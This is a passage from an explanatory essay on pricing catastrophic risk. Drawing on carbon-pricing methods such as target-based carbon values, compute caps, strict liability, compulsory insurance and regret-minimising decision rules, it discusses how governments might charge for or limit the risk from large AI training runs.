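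### A price that meets a chosen limit

A government can also choose a limit first and set whatever price is needed to meet it. Suppose it wants to cut emissions by 30 million tonnes a year, and the most expensive measure needed costs £100 a tonne. A tax of £100 a tonne should then achieve this cut, since companies will adopt every measure that costs no more than the tax.

The United Kingdom has valued carbon this way since 2009, the year after Parliament made emissions targets legally binding. In 2021 the government valued a tonne emitted in 2020 at £241, with a range of £120 to £361. The method needs no damage function, and it has lasted longer than any American figure, through changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024. But it is also vulnerable to politics, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the law behind the targets.

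Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz have recommended deriving the American figure from a target too. The approach appeals to people who distrust damage estimates, because engineers can observe what a wind farm costs. But choosing a sensible target for emissions still takes physics. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C. A government that wants to limit further warming can use that coefficient to work out how many more tonnes the world can emit.

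A government might decide to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI catastrophe per year. That limit allows ten large training runs a year if each adds 0.001 percentage points of risk, but none if each adds 0.1 points. Turning a tolerable risk into a limit on activity therefore still requires the missing response coefficient.

The government could skip that step by capping total training compute and auctioning permits. The auction would show what developers will pay for compute, but not how dangerous it is, so officials would have to guess at the risk when setting the cap. A cap may still be a better choice than a tax. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limiting quantities tends to be safer than setting prices when harm rises steeply with each extra unit. AI risk may be like that if there is a dangerous threshold, but officials would need to know roughly where it is.

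### A range with a minimum

Agencies could publish low, central and high values and require every decision to use at least the low one. This makes the uncertainty explicit, and if a measure passes at the low value, nobody needs to argue about the high one. Lesser, though hostile to the carbon figure, accepts that imperfect estimates of such costs are better than nothing. He objects that a figure becomes arbitrary when decisions depend on small differences in a value that nobody knows. With a range, agencies can at least see when a decision depends on such differences.

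The minimum works only if sceptics accept it. For carbon, NHTSA's lawyer conceded $3 under questioning. For AI, one could start from the 0.1 percent that the sceptics in FRI's follow-up study gave for this century. If cancelling one training run removed a tenth of that, the minimum charge on the run would be

0.01% × 340 million × $10 million = $340 billion

which would stop any run. If cancelling it removed nothing, the minimum would be zero. The sceptics' low probability has hardly helped, because the bottom of the range depends on the share of the risk that one run adds.

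Some of this difficulty disappears if the minimum has a more modest purpose. Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes could pay for oversight as well as correct harm. To use invented figures, if inspecting frontier developers cost $500 million a year and they spent $50 billion on training, a 1 percent levy on that spending would cover the inspections. Accountants could check the real figures. Someone would still have to decide how much inspection the danger warrants, but a legislature makes that kind of decision whenever it funds a regulator. The levy would do little to discourage dangerous training.

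### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes, even if the developer wasn't careless. The government doesn't have to estimate a probability in advance, because the developer has its own reason to do so. This works well for harms the developer can afford to pay for.

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only one percent of that, $10 million, and it would pay nothing in an extinction.

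Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before the harm occurs. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and share larger losses among themselves, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress would have to decide what happens beyond that. An AI scheme could copy this structure, and insurers would have reason to inspect their customers' safeguards. But insurers now cap or exclude many AI losses, and a premium for $16 billion of cover is little help in estimating the chance of a $10 trillion loss. Trout proposes that the government insure losses beyond that cover, for a fee based on a survey of experts.

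The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested letting courts impose extra damages for near misses. If an incident does limited harm but could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk it took. Suppose the incident could have killed a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. If the court finds that the chance was 1 in 10,000, the extra damages are $1 billion, and if it finds 1 in a million, they are $10 million. The court would still rely on experts to estimate the probability, but they would be testifying about a particular event with logs and witnesses, which is easier than estimating the risk for a century. Courts could not impose these damages before the first catastrophe if no near miss preceded it.

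### Deciding without a probability

Economists and philosophers have also devised rules for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. Weitzman's dismal theorem gives a reason to want such a rule. If climate change might reduce people to bare subsistence, they would place an enormous value on a little more food or shelter. A small probability of an almost unlimited loss can then make the expected loss infinite, in which case no social cost of carbon exists. Pindyck and Nordhaus think the infinite result requires extreme assumptions. A modeller can avoid it by setting an upper limit on the loss, but the price then depends on that limit.

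The simplest rule, maximin, ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst outcome, which makes it a poor guide to pricing AI risk. If a safety measure cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, the worst outcome is still extinction, so maximin gives no reason to pay even a dollar for it. If a measure removed the risk entirely, maximin would justify paying almost any price.

Another rule is to minimise regret across a range of probabilities, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the true risk. Suppose a measure costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, and that we again count only American lives, at $10 million each.

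| True risk | Value of the measure | Regret if the government pays | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.03 trillion | $0.97 trillion | 0 |
| 0.38% | $1.29 trillion | 0 | $0.29 trillion |
| 3% | $10.2 trillion | 0 | $9.2 trillion |

If the probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.38 percent, the largest possible regret is $0.97 trillion from paying and $0.29 trillion from not paying, so the government should not pay. If the range extends to 3 percent, the government should pay. The rule doesn't require a single probability, but its result depends on the top of the range, so the government still has to choose between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'.

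A more cautious rule calculates the expected loss at the highest probability in the range. It would approve the measure in both cases, but it ignores every estimate except the highest credible one. Anyone who could get 12 percent accepted as credible would quadruple the spending justified at 3 percent, without new evidence about AI.
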